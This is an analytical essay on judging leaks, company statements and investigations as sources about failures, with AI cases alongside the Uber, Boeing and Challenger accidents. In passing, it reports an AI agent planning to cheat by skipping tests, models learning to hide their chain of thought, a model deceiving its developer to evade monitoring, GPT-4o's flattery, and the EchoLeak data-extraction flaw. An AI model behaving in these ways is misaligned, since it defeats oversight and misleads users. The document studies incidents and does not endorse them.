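# Leaks, Company Statements and Formal Investigations as Sources of Truth about AI Failures

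## Leaks, company statements and investigations defined

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails, the public may hear of it from an employee who talks to a reporter, the company that built the system, outsiders who come across traces of the failure, or an official body that investigates. These sources see different parts of the event and have different reasons to speak or keep quiet. Comparing them requires precise terms, because in everyday speech people call almost any scoop a leak and almost any outside inquiry independent.

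A 2026 case shows how the accounts can differ. On 10 February, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed her messages months earlier and that some had urged senior managers to contact the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. A company spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had suspended the account, but that the activity did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". British Columbia's privacy commissioner has not yet reported findings. The commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and in October the company asked a court to review that order, as The Canadian Press reported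 in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The staff and the company give nearly the same account of events, in which people at OpenAI noticed the messages in June 2025 and nobody called the police. They disagree about how alarming the messages were, and the public could check that only against fragments that the magazine Mother Jones had published. OpenAI fought to keep the full chat logs secret, but on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered their release, except for passages on weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

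### What counts as an AI incident

The most commonly borrowed definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also uses it. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

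Other definitions set different requirements for harm, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "alleged" harm and near harm, so an entry may rest on an unproven account. Under the European Union's AI Act, an event is a "serious incident" only if harm has actually occurred. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, also covers some events that harm no one, such as when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

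The broad sense of "failure", which includes near misses, is the useful one for comparing sources. A near miss has no victim, and often nobody outside the company can notice it. The public then learns of it only if staff or the company disclose it.

### Leaks and what resembles them

A *leak* is an insider's unauthorised disclosure of non-public information to the press or the public. An insider is anyone whose work gives them access to that information, including contractors.

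A *whistleblower report* is an insider's report of suspected wrongdoing or danger through a channel that the law recognises, such as a regulator. An engineer who sends a worrying memo to a regulator has made a whistleblower report, but sending the same memo to a newspaper would be a leak. Legal protection depends on the topic as well as the channel. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that many existing protections centre on violations of law, while a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

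An *outside discovery* is evidence of a failure found by people with no inside access, such as researchers or victims. Security researchers made one in 2025 when they found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data. (The name is unlucky here. No insider leaked anything.)

A *company statement* is anything the responsible company publishes or tells officials about an incident. This includes the company's technical reports, however long and candid, because the company chose what went in them.

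Some stories that look like leaks are actually company or government statements. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, a study of the US executive branch, Pozen (2013) distinguishes leaks from "plants", which superiors have authorised, and coins "pleaks" for the large grey area between full authorisation and none. He thinks most disclosures fall in that grey area. He also argues that officials tolerate real leaks partly because the leaks keep the source of any unattributed story in doubt, which lets senior people plant their own. The federal government prosecuted roughly a dozen people for leaks to the media in the ninety-six years after the Espionage Act of 1917. A Salem Press reference entry gives the motives for a disguised briefing as shaping opinion, releasing bad news without taking the blame, or trying out a policy before announcing it. This evidence is about governments, but a company that has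 had an incident has at least the first two motives. An anonymous briefing that a company authorises counts as a company statement, whatever the newspaper calls the source.

A leaked draft of an official report comes from the investigating body or from someone to whom that body showed the text. It may contain findings that the investigators later change or drop. To a newspaper reader, it can look much like a *preliminary report*, which the investigating body publishes early and limits to established facts, before making any finding of cause.

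Readers often cannot tell which of these they are reading. The Canadian Press noted in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) that Mother Jones did not describe its sources when it printed its first excerpts in September 2026. The logs might have come from someone at OpenAI, from the police side or from someone close to the lawsuits. Only some of those sources would make the excerpts an insider's leak about OpenAI, and each would suggest a different motive for choosing those excerpts.

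### Reviews, investigations and court records

An *independent investigation* is an inquiry by a body that sets its own scope, can compel evidence and decides what it publishes. In a *commissioned review*, the company invites outsiders to conduct the inquiry and sets its scope and their access. These reviewers may be just as able and honest, but they cannot force the company to widen the scope or give them more access.

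Journalists tend not to distinguish independent audits from commissioned reviews. After one of OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026, the company asked METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, to examine it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) calls the result an independent audit, but it was a commissioned review by the definition above. Three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn feared that the company would give outside auditors "much more limited access and scope", which assumes that the company controls that access. Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking of any outside test of a model whether the developer pays the testers and whether it limits what they may disclose.

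An enforcement case is an investigation into whether somebody broke the law. Four Canadian privacy regulators completed one in May 2026, which had begun in 2023 with a complaint about personal data. They summarised it in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The regulators drew on written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers, interviews with its employees, their own tests of ChatGPT and published research, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. A regulator of this kind can be fully independent and still leave much of a failure unexplained, because it investigates compliance, and many causes of failure don't involve breaking the law.

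A *safety investigation* is an independent inquiry into the causes of a failure. It aims to prevent a repeat and does not assign legal blame. An air accident board, for example, may admit a *party*, which is a company or other organisation that contributes expertise under confidentiality rules. The aircraft's maker can be a party, which raises concern because it has a stake in the findings.

Legislative inquiries are harder to classify. A committee can often summon witnesses and choose its own questions, so it may meet the formal test of independence. But its members are politicians who choose questions partly for their public effect, and the committee may have nobody who can check technical answers.

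Lawsuits are more likely to produce records than findings. Plaintiffs ask for whatever helps their claim, and a judge decides how much of it the public may see. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US statute on stored communications as reasons to keep the ChatGPT logs sealed. Judge Corley rejected these arguments, noting among other things that neither the police nor the province had asked for the logs to stay sealed. Her order makes the conversations public but does not explain why ChatGPT responded as it did, and if the parties settle, a court may never explain it.

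### Three hard cases

Suppose someone comments anonymously under a news article that a company shipped a model over the objections of its own safety team. Nothing shows that the writer is an insider, so for now the comment is just a claim, neither a leak nor an outside discovery. A reporter or investigator may be able to check details in it, such as a project name or the date of a meeting. If those details match records that no outsider could have seen, the comment was a leak from the start, even if nobody ever identifies the writer.

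*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter by dismissed OpenAI staff Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mixes features of an internal report, a leak and an argument. It resembles an internal report of danger because it is addressed to three bodies with oversight of safety at the company, but the three also published it. Some of its contents were non-public, such as how one of them came to have access to an executive's email, so the letter is partly a leak unless OpenAI had cleared it. Much of the rest is argument and recommendation. The three signed it, so others can question them, but they also had reputations to defend. They are well placed to describe what they did themselves. They say they did not give The Information, a technology news site, an earlier story about OpenAI's models, and do not know who did.

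*Retaliation* means punishing an insider for a disclosure, by dismissal, lawsuit, loss of pay or exclusion. In the same case, the dismissals are a fact, but whether they were retaliation depends on OpenAI's motive, which the two sides describe differently. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and told Fortune that it had found a pattern of violations of its information-handling rules. Korbak said the company told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

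A regulator's official may brief a reporter and ask not to be named. The briefing is an unattributed official statement if superiors approved it, and a leak from the investigating body if they did not. Quite possibly it is one of Pozen's pleaks, and even the official could not say exactly which it is. How the official knows matters more to anyone weighing the story. Early on, the regulator's information is often whatever the company reported to it, so a newspaper that prints the company's version and then an official's agreement may have one source rather than two. *Corroboration* is support for a claim from evidence that does not derive from the same source, so the official's agreement would not qualify in that case.

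The briefing can do damage even if it is accurate. *Contamination* occurs when published information changes witnesses' memories, investigators' hypotheses or parties' conduct. For example, an engineer who reads the official's theory before being interviewed may remember the week of the incident a little differently.

### What an account can answer

An account of an incident may address five separate questions:

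- whether something happened;
- what happened;
- how large it was;
- why it happened;
- who knew, and when.

A source can be good on one of these and poor on another, so a single "reliability" grade leaves out most of what a reader needs.

For example, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Users could see that something had happened and what it was, so they were reliable sources on the first two questions. On the fourth question, the cause, OpenAI offered only a hypothesis, even though it had all the internal evidence. It suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined.

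Similar incidents can also have different causes. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, with similar harms. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. Journalists, or people building a database from news reports, could easily record both as the same kind of event.

It is mostly up to the company to say how large a failure was, because it can search every conversation while a user sees only one. But the company also has an interest in counting narrowly. Counting is partly a conceptual problem too. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that a single model spreads across many separate deployments. Two honest accounts could differ a great deal on scale for that reason alone.

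Insiders are most useful for establishing who knew about a failure and when. The Journal's story about Tumbler Ridge is strong on this but does little to explain why ChatGPT answered the way it did. The Mother Jones excerpts, if genuine, are good evidence of what happened but don't cover the staff debate. The company is in an awkward position on who knew and when, because the answer bears directly on its liability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, eventually apologised to the town for the failure to alert police, but a spokesperson would not go beyond his letter, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026).

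### The evidence an AI incident leaves

Most of what could settle these questions is digital, and most of it sits with the company.

| Evidence | What it helps to answer | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: prompts, material the system read, actions, outputs, times | Whether, what, how large | The company; users and victims have their own side |
| Transcripts of model reasoning | Why, at the level of a single action | The company, as a rule |
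| Model version, settings and change logs | Why; also needed to re-run the event | The company |
| Training data and human feedback | Why, at the level of the model's general behaviour | The company |
| Staff messages, approvals and risk records | Who knew when; why safeguards failed | The company and the staff involved |

A transcript is firm evidence of what a model wrote but weaker evidence of why it acted. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This can be very revealing, as when an OpenAI agent in one evaluation wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping the tests. But Ezell and colleagues also cite findings that the written reasoning does not always match what produced the action, and that training a model against bad thoughts can teach it to hide them.

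EchoLeak shows what outsiders can and can't learn without this material. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what could happen but not how or why the assistant complied, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix addresses the cause. Public incident databases have the same gap because they draw largely on news articles. The company also isn't always the first to notice an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

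An insider who leaks will usually have only part of this evidence, such as messages from their own team or perhaps a screenshot of a log. Few could hand over a working copy of the model, which a journalist would need to re-run the event.

The evidence is also kept for only a limited time. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. The remedy is a *preservation order*, a binding instruction to keep logs, model versions and messages that may be evidence. Somebody must first know that there is something to preserve, so when records are deleted after 30 days, a rough early tip may be more useful to an investigator than an excellent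 account that arrives six months later.

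## How to score an early account against what was found later

The first account of a failure usually makes several claims, and later evidence may support some and contradict others. Scoring the account fairly therefore requires scoring each claim separately.

The scorer first writes each claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "The software failed" is too vague, because almost any later finding would fit it. "The sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software did not brake" is specific enough, but it needs to be split into two claims, since either half could be false without the other. The scorer also records how many days after the event each claim was published and how the speaker knew it. The scorer leaves out anything the public already knew, so that a source can't score well just by repeating the date and place of the accident.

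Each claim then gets one of four verdicts. It is *confirmed* if later, better evidence supports it as worded, allowing for rounding. It is *partly right* if its main point is correct but a detail that matters to the cause or scale is inaccurate, and *wrong* if the evidence contradicts it. It is *never settled* if nobody checked it or nobody could. Unsettled claims stay in the table, because dropping them would make a source look more reliable than anyone has shown it to be.

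### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself, with an Uber operator in the driver's seat, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash suits the method because four accounts of it appeared at long intervals, and the last drew on detailed data from the car.

Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, gave the first account the day after the crash. She told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber "would likely not be at fault", according to Techdirt's *Tempe Police Chief Indicates The Uber Self-Driving Car Probably Isn't At Fault* (2018). She had watched video from the car and thought the crash would have been hard for a human or a computer to avoid, because Herzberg came "from the shadows right into the roadway". Phoenix New Times pointed out that her department's investigation had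 just begun.

On 7 May, The Information published a leak from two people briefed about the crash. They said the sensors had detected Herzberg but the software had decided it didn't need to react right away, Highways Magazine reported. Self-driving software has to ignore "false positives", such as a plastic bag floating over the road. One source said Uber's "tuning went too far" toward ignoring them, according to The Daily Beast. The Information also reported that the cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) were all working correctly, according to Gizmodo Australia.

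The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, issued its *Preliminary Report* on 24 May, with a notice that the contents would "be supplemented or corrected". The board adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, on 19 November 2019.

| Claim | Days after crash | What the final report found (day 611) | Verdict |
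|---|---|---|---|
| **Police chief** | | | |
| Uber was probably not at fault | 1 | Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash | Wrong on causes; legal fault never settled by the NTSB |
| Any driver, human or automated, would have struggled to avoid it | 1 | An attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften it | Wrong |
| Herzberg came from the shadows right into the road | 1 | Streetlights lit her path, and the operator had a clear line of sight for at least 5.6 seconds | Wrong |
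| **Leak to The Information** | | | |
| The sensors detected her | 50 | Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact | Confirmed |
| The sensors worked correctly | 50 | The system reported no sensor failure | Confirmed |
| The software did not react right away | 50 | It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for a second | Confirmed |
| The reason was tuning against false positives | 50 | Fear of false alarms explains the last delay but not the earlier ones | Partly right |
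| Uber's executives believed this explanation | 50 | No finding on what executives believed | Never settled |
| **Preliminary report** | | | |
| The system first observed her about 6 seconds before impact | 67 | 5.6 seconds | Confirmed |
| The software classed her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle | 67 | Vehicle first, then repeated switches | Partly right |
| It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking | 67 | 1.2 seconds | Confirmed |
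| Emergency braking was off under computer control (Uber's account) | 67 | The system could brake up to a set limit if that would prevent a collision | Partly right |
| The design included no alert to the operator | 67 | An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact | Wrong as worded |

The chief was wrong because she trusted the video. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably better than the video suggests. On 22 March, three days after the chief spoke, her officers ran a test there. One of them, driving the same car, could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet, which is almost ten seconds away at 45 mph. That officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so the test overstates how well an ordinary driver would see. Even so, the police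 had good evidence against their chief's account within four days of the crash.

The chief's remark about fault is harder to score, because "fault" can mean legal blame or causal contribution. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but its findings show that the remark fails as a statement about causes. It named the operator's failure to watch the road, because of her phone, as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported that the board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

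The leak was more accurate about what happened than about why. In the 4.4 seconds after the radar first detected Herzberg, the software classed her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the class changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, a flaw that Fortune reported in November 2019, when the board released more than 400 pages of documents. The one-second pause began only after all this. Uber had added it because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The leak's explanation fits that pause quite well, but an engineer who relied on it might have retuned the software without fixing the larger problem.

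The timings in the NTSB's preliminary report on the fatal Uber crash were within half a second of the later findings. The passage on emergency braking needed correcting, but it included the words "According to Uber", as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Releases Preliminary Report on Fatal Uber Crash* (2018). That error should count against Uber at least as much as against the investigators.

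Adding up the verdicts would not rank the accounts fairly, because merging the leak's two overlapping claims about the sensors would change its total. The leak gave the public a largely correct outline of what happened 17 days before the first official report. For a year and a half, no public account correctly explained why it happened.

### How far a leak should move belief

A scorer works with hindsight. Someone who reads a leak on the day has to decide how much to believe it, and the standard tool for that is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

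odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a real failure would produce such a story 20% of the time, and the same story would appear 5% of the time without one, the ratio is 4. The story is evidence of a failure even though most real failures would never leak, because it would appear even more rarely if there were no failure.

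If a reader gives a claim a 30% chance before the leak, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. A leak with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 1.71, a probability of 63%. The table continues from there. Its ratios are illustrations, and nobody has measured them for leaks about AI.

| Evidence | Ratios | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.43 | 30% |
| One leak | 4 | 1.71 | 63% |
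| The leak and a second, independent source of equal strength | 4 × 4 | 6.86 | 87% |
| The leak and a source that mostly repeats it | 4 × 1.2 | 2.06 | 67% |
| The leak and a routine denial | 4 × 0.67 | 1.14 | 53% |
| The leak and a specific, checkable denial | 4 × 0.2 | 0.34 | 26% |

The gap between 87% and 67% comes entirely from whether the sources are treated as independent. The Information had two sources, but both had been "briefed about the matter". If they attended the same briefing, the second source did little more than confirm that the first had not made the story up. The many outlets that rewrote the story added no evidence, so they get a ratio of 1.

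Official evidence deserves the same scrutiny. Uber supplied the NTSB with the data from its driving system. Where investigators could check that data against Volvo's built-in recorders, the two agreed, which corroborates the car's speed and movements. Investigators had no second record of the software's changing classifications of Herzberg, because Volvo's own pedestrian-detection system was switched off.

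The ratio can also differ between claims in one story. People who have heard the results of an internal inquiry probably deserve a ratio of 4 on whether the sensors detected the pedestrian. But they may be repeating an early theory they only half understood when they explain why the software failed. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the probability of that explanation from 30% to only 39%.

The weight a denial deserves depends on how readily the company denies true stories. If it denies 90% of false stories and 60% of true ones, the ratio is 60 divided by 90, or 0.67, and its denial lowers the reader's estimate from 63% to 53%. If the company denies everything, its denials carry no information. A denial deserves much more weight when it is specific, when logs could expose it, and when lying would seriously harm the company. If a company would issue such a denial for half of false stories but only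 a tenth of true ones, the ratio is 0.2 and the estimate drops to 26%, below where it started.

By the same arithmetic, a company's silence can be evidence that a story is true. The company that denies 90% of false stories stays silent on 10% of them, but on 40% of true ones. Its silence is therefore four times as likely when the story is true, which makes it as strong as a second independent leak. This doesn't work when lawyers forbid comment on anything under investigation. Uber responded to The Information's story by saying it was "actively cooperating with the NTSB in their investigation" (KTAR, *Uber crash due to software programmed to ignore objects in road*, 2018). It could have said that whether the leak was right or wrong, so the statement should not have changed a reader's view much.

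Denials need splitting into separate claims too. A company may firmly deny one detail, such as a date or a number, without disputing the main claim. The ratio then applies only to that detail.

### Evidence on how often insiders are right

Ideally, the prior and the ratios would come from track records. The closest large datasets cover corporate fraud and company hotlines, and neither measures quite the right thing.

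Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first exposes fraud. They started with 2,171 US securities class actions from 1996 to 2004 and excluded all but large domestic companies, along with suits that looked frivolous. This left 216 alleged frauds, and they read roughly 800 news items on each. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed the most of these, at 17%, followed by short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) at 14.5%. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, 7%. When cases were weighted by the size of fines and settlements, the media's share rose to almost a quarter.

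These figures probably understate the role of insiders. Dyck and colleagues credited the media only when a story cited no other source, even an anonymous one, but they concede that an employee may have secretly tipped off whoever got the credit. They also credited whoever set events in motion, so for Enron they named the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

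For a reader weighing a leak, the more serious limit is that the sample was built from cases of fraud. It shows how often an employee is the one who speaks when there is something to expose, but not how often employees who speak are right, because a false accusation that went nowhere would never enter the data. The sample therefore helps estimate the numerator of the likelihood ratio but not the denominator.

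Dyck and colleagues provide indirect evidence on motive. Among employees who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82% said that they were fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed as a result. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can collect a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. The risk to an employee's job ought to raise the ratio somewhat, since few people would take that risk for a story they don't believe, but it is weaker evidence that they understood what they saw.

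Hotline data are better for estimating accuracy because they include reports that turned out to be unfounded. For its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems, collected 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation found that 44% of the allegations it resolved were at least partly correct. The median was 50% for named reporters and 34% for anonymous ones, so the odds of such a finding were about twice as high when the reporter gave a name. This may be partly because investigators can ask named reporters further questions. In the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing.

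The subject of a report matters more than whether the reporter gave a name. Organisations upheld 74% of reports about data privacy and 69% of those about product quality and safety, but only 16% of those about retaliation. A data breach leaves records, whereas a finding of retaliation depends on a manager's motive, and the employer is judging its own managers. NAVEX also excludes cases closed for "insufficient information". If, hypothetically, a fifth of all reports closed that way, a 44% rate would mean that organisations upheld only about 35% of all the reports they received.

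In *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch wrote that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a second-hand report than a first-hand one. They studied more than two million NAVEX reports from over 1,000 listed US companies between 2004 and 2017. They suggest that people who took part in wrongdoing are afraid to report it, while petty complaints tend to come first-hand from the person with the grievance. A first-hand account can fail, as the Tempe operator's did. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip, and the tablet had logged no input from her since she re-engaged the driving system 19 minutes earlier.

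However, "substantiated" means only that a manager agreed with the report. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) says that in later experiments on the same puzzle, managers tended to see second-hand reporters as helpful people who had already checked their information. Some of the gap may therefore reflect whom managers prefer to believe. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since the same summary puts it at "nearly twice as likely".

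Lawsuits offer a check that does not depend on managers' opinions. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that companies whose use of internal reporting was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the following three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. This is consistent with internal reports containing real information that companies act on. But it is a correlation, and well-run companies may attract both more internal reports and fewer lawsuits.

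None of these rates applies directly to leaks about AI systems, because hotline reports are mostly about workplace conduct and no reporter or editor has screened them. Based on these rates, a 30% prior still seems reasonable for an unsupported anonymous claim, and perhaps a little low for a claim about a safety defect.

### Biases in the record

If people compile a list of leaks from memory, the leaks will look more accurate than they were, because stories that are later confirmed get retold, while those that come to nothing seldom get a follow-up. The remedy is to list leaks as they appear and check all of them later.

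A leak may also cause the inquiry that confirms it. Leaks that prompt an investigation get a verdict, while most others are scored as never settled. Investigators testing a leaker's theory may also look hardest at the cause the leaker named. The Tempe case mostly avoids these problems, because NTSB investigators were at the site within four days of the crash and the leak came six weeks after that.

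Scorers are also biased, because they already know the outcome when they decide what counts as a claim. Dyck and colleagues handled a similar problem by having a research assistant and at least one of the three authors code each case separately. A year later they coded every case again without looking at the earlier answers. For leaks, one person could split the account into claims before another person checks them against the final report.

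The final report can also be wrong, or at least open to dispute. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green accepts the NTSB's point that dozens of uneventful trips along the same route had made the operator less vigilant, but he finds it inexplicable that the board then named her as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributing one. His objection concerns which of several agreed causes should rank first, and it doesn't affect the 5.6 seconds or the 637 feet. A scorer who agrees with him would judge the police chief's remark about fault even more harshly. If scorers record which finding each verdict depends on, they can revise only the affected verdicts when a finding is overturned.

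## When insider leaks were right and when they were wrong

An insider's account of a failure is likely to be more reliable on what happened than on why, as the leak about the Tempe crash was. Insiders know what they saw, what was said in meetings they attended and what their login lets them read. But the cause of a serious failure often involves several teams, a supplier and perhaps a regulator, and few employees can see into all of those.

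It also matters whether a leak is a document or testimony. A document shows what somebody wrote before they knew the outcome, and reporters can ask the company whether it is genuine. But it may be a draft, one page out of hundreds, or mistaken. Testimony can supply the context that a document lacks, but it depends on the speaker's memory and honesty. It is first-hand if the speaker took part in or watched the events, and second-hand if they heard or read about them. A person who describes a memo that no reporter has seen is giving second-hand testimony, even if the memo exists.

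### The Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a nearly new Boeing 737-9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that a few airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Ten days later, according to emptywheel's *Boeing 737 MAX 9*, the aviation site Leeham News published an article on Boeing's inspection procedures, and someone who claimed to be a current Boeing employee left a very long comment under it.

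The blog post *In Boeing production speak, this is a “process failure”* (jmason.ie, 2024) reproduces the comment. The commenter described two computer systems at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. One holds the official build record of each aircraft. The other is a message board with no formal authority, where staff chase up problems. According to the commenter, staff used the message board to discuss opening the plug, but nobody created the "removal" record in the official system that would have sent an inspector to check the bolts afterwards.

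Seventeen months later, the NTSB published its findings in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), so readers can compare each leaked claim with those findings.

| Claim in the comment | What the NTSB found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The four bolts that hold the plug down were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft | The same | Confirmed |
| On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff wrote up damaged rivets at the left plug | They wrote up five, in the frame beside the plug | Confirmed |
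| Workers for Spirit AeroSystems, the fuselage supplier, painted over the rivets instead of replacing them | Boeing's inspectors recorded this on 6 September | Confirmed |
| Staff had to open the plug to replace a damaged pressure seal | Boeing staff opened it so that Spirit could reach the rivets | Wrong |
| Staff discussed on the message board whether the job needed a removal record | A message of 17 September dealt with this question | Confirmed |
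| Nobody created the record, so no inspector checked the bolts | The same | Confirmed |
| The reason was that somebody decided the plug only needed opening, not removing | The NTSB could not establish why nobody created the record | Never settled |
| The bolts were probably on a workbench or in a scrap bin | Nobody found them | Never settled |

The claim about missing bolts deserves the least credit because NTSB investigators had already raised that possibility publicly. The claims about the paint, the messages and the missing record were more valuable because an outsider could hardly have guessed them.

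The comment also came before the NTSB's preliminary report, which was released a month after the accident and confirmed that the bolts were missing at delivery and that Boeing's factory had opened the plug for the rivet repair. At that point, Boeing had still not supplied records of who opened and closed the plug, according to The Chronicle's *Key bolts missing when Boeing delivered Alaska blowout jet, NTSB report says*. The commenter had already explained why such a record might not exist.

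The writer of the comment probably got the seal wrong because they seem to have read about the repair rather than watched it. They refer to "frantic" postings about the seal and admit to "reading between the lines". The Spirit mechanic who did the repair gives a different account in The Seattle Times' *Inside Boeing's Factory Lapses that Led to the Alaska Air Blowout*. She describes photographing her own arm holding the rubber seal aside, to show her manager that she could do the work without removing the seal. The error doesn't affect the point about the bolts, which had to come out before anyone could open the plug for any reason.

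The writer did not claim to know who had decided against a removal record, and called that "a fun question for investigators". The investigators could not answer it. The NTSB collected statements from dozens of workers and interviewed 17 people from Boeing's production line, but none of them said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. Boeing kept its factory security video for only 30 days, so the footage was gone months before the accident. The documents were far more useful in this case than the workers' accounts.

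Boeing's senior vice president of quality did worse on this point than the anonymous commenter. In June 2024, she told reporters that "we know the move crew closed the plug", referring to the workers who prepare aircraft to leave the factory. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to its investigative information because of that briefing and another disclosure. When investigators questioned her at a hearing in August, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed the plug.

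The comment's account of the causes was sound but incomplete. The writer blamed a poor quality culture, many defects from Spirit and confusion between two record systems. The NTSB also found problems with Boeing's instruction on when to create a removal record, which was more than 50 pages long and gave more exceptions than directions. It had caused compliance problems for at least ten years, and the Federal Aviation Administration had failed to spot the pattern. In addition, the only door mechanic with experience of opening these plugs was on leave on both relevant days. Someone who had only the comment would have known to check other aircraft for missing bolts, which was urgent, but not to rewrite the instruction.

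### Challenger's seals

The leaks about the space shuttle Challenger included documents and first-hand accounts, which were useful for answering different questions. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA would not discuss the cause, but Jay Barbree of NBC News soon quoted sources who said that film showed a rupture at or near a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, according to CBS News' *Voyage Into History*.

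On 9 February, The New York Times reported that NASA had received warnings about the boosters. The story drew on internal papers, including a memo that Richard Cook, a NASA budget analyst, had written in July 1985. Cook had warned that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints might fail and that this was compromising flight safety. The O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping between the rocket's segments. Cook had learned about the problem by asking NASA's engineers, so the memo was genuine but its technical content was second-hand.

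The story changed the official inquiry's timetable almost at once. The commission, which President Reagan had appointed under former secretary of state William Rogers, entered the article into its records the next day. In a closed session that day, NASA officials gave the commission documents on the seals at its request. According to the hearing transcripts of the Presidential Commission (1986), Rogers opened a public session on 11 February by asking to limit it, as far as possible, to the seals. He referred to Cook's memo as having "appeared in the press", and Cook testified that day. Lit Hub's *How Legendary Physicist Richard Feynman Helped Crack the Case* also dates the commission's new urgency to the Times report.

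Cook's memo mainly helped show who knew about the seal problem, and when. It can't be credited with leading the commission to the cause, because the film had already pointed to a booster joint and NASA's own task force was studying the boosters along with everything else. Cook wrote the memo six months before the flight, so it could not show that a seal had failed. The commission would probably have found the memo eventually among NASA's many thousands of pages, but perhaps much later and behind closed doors.

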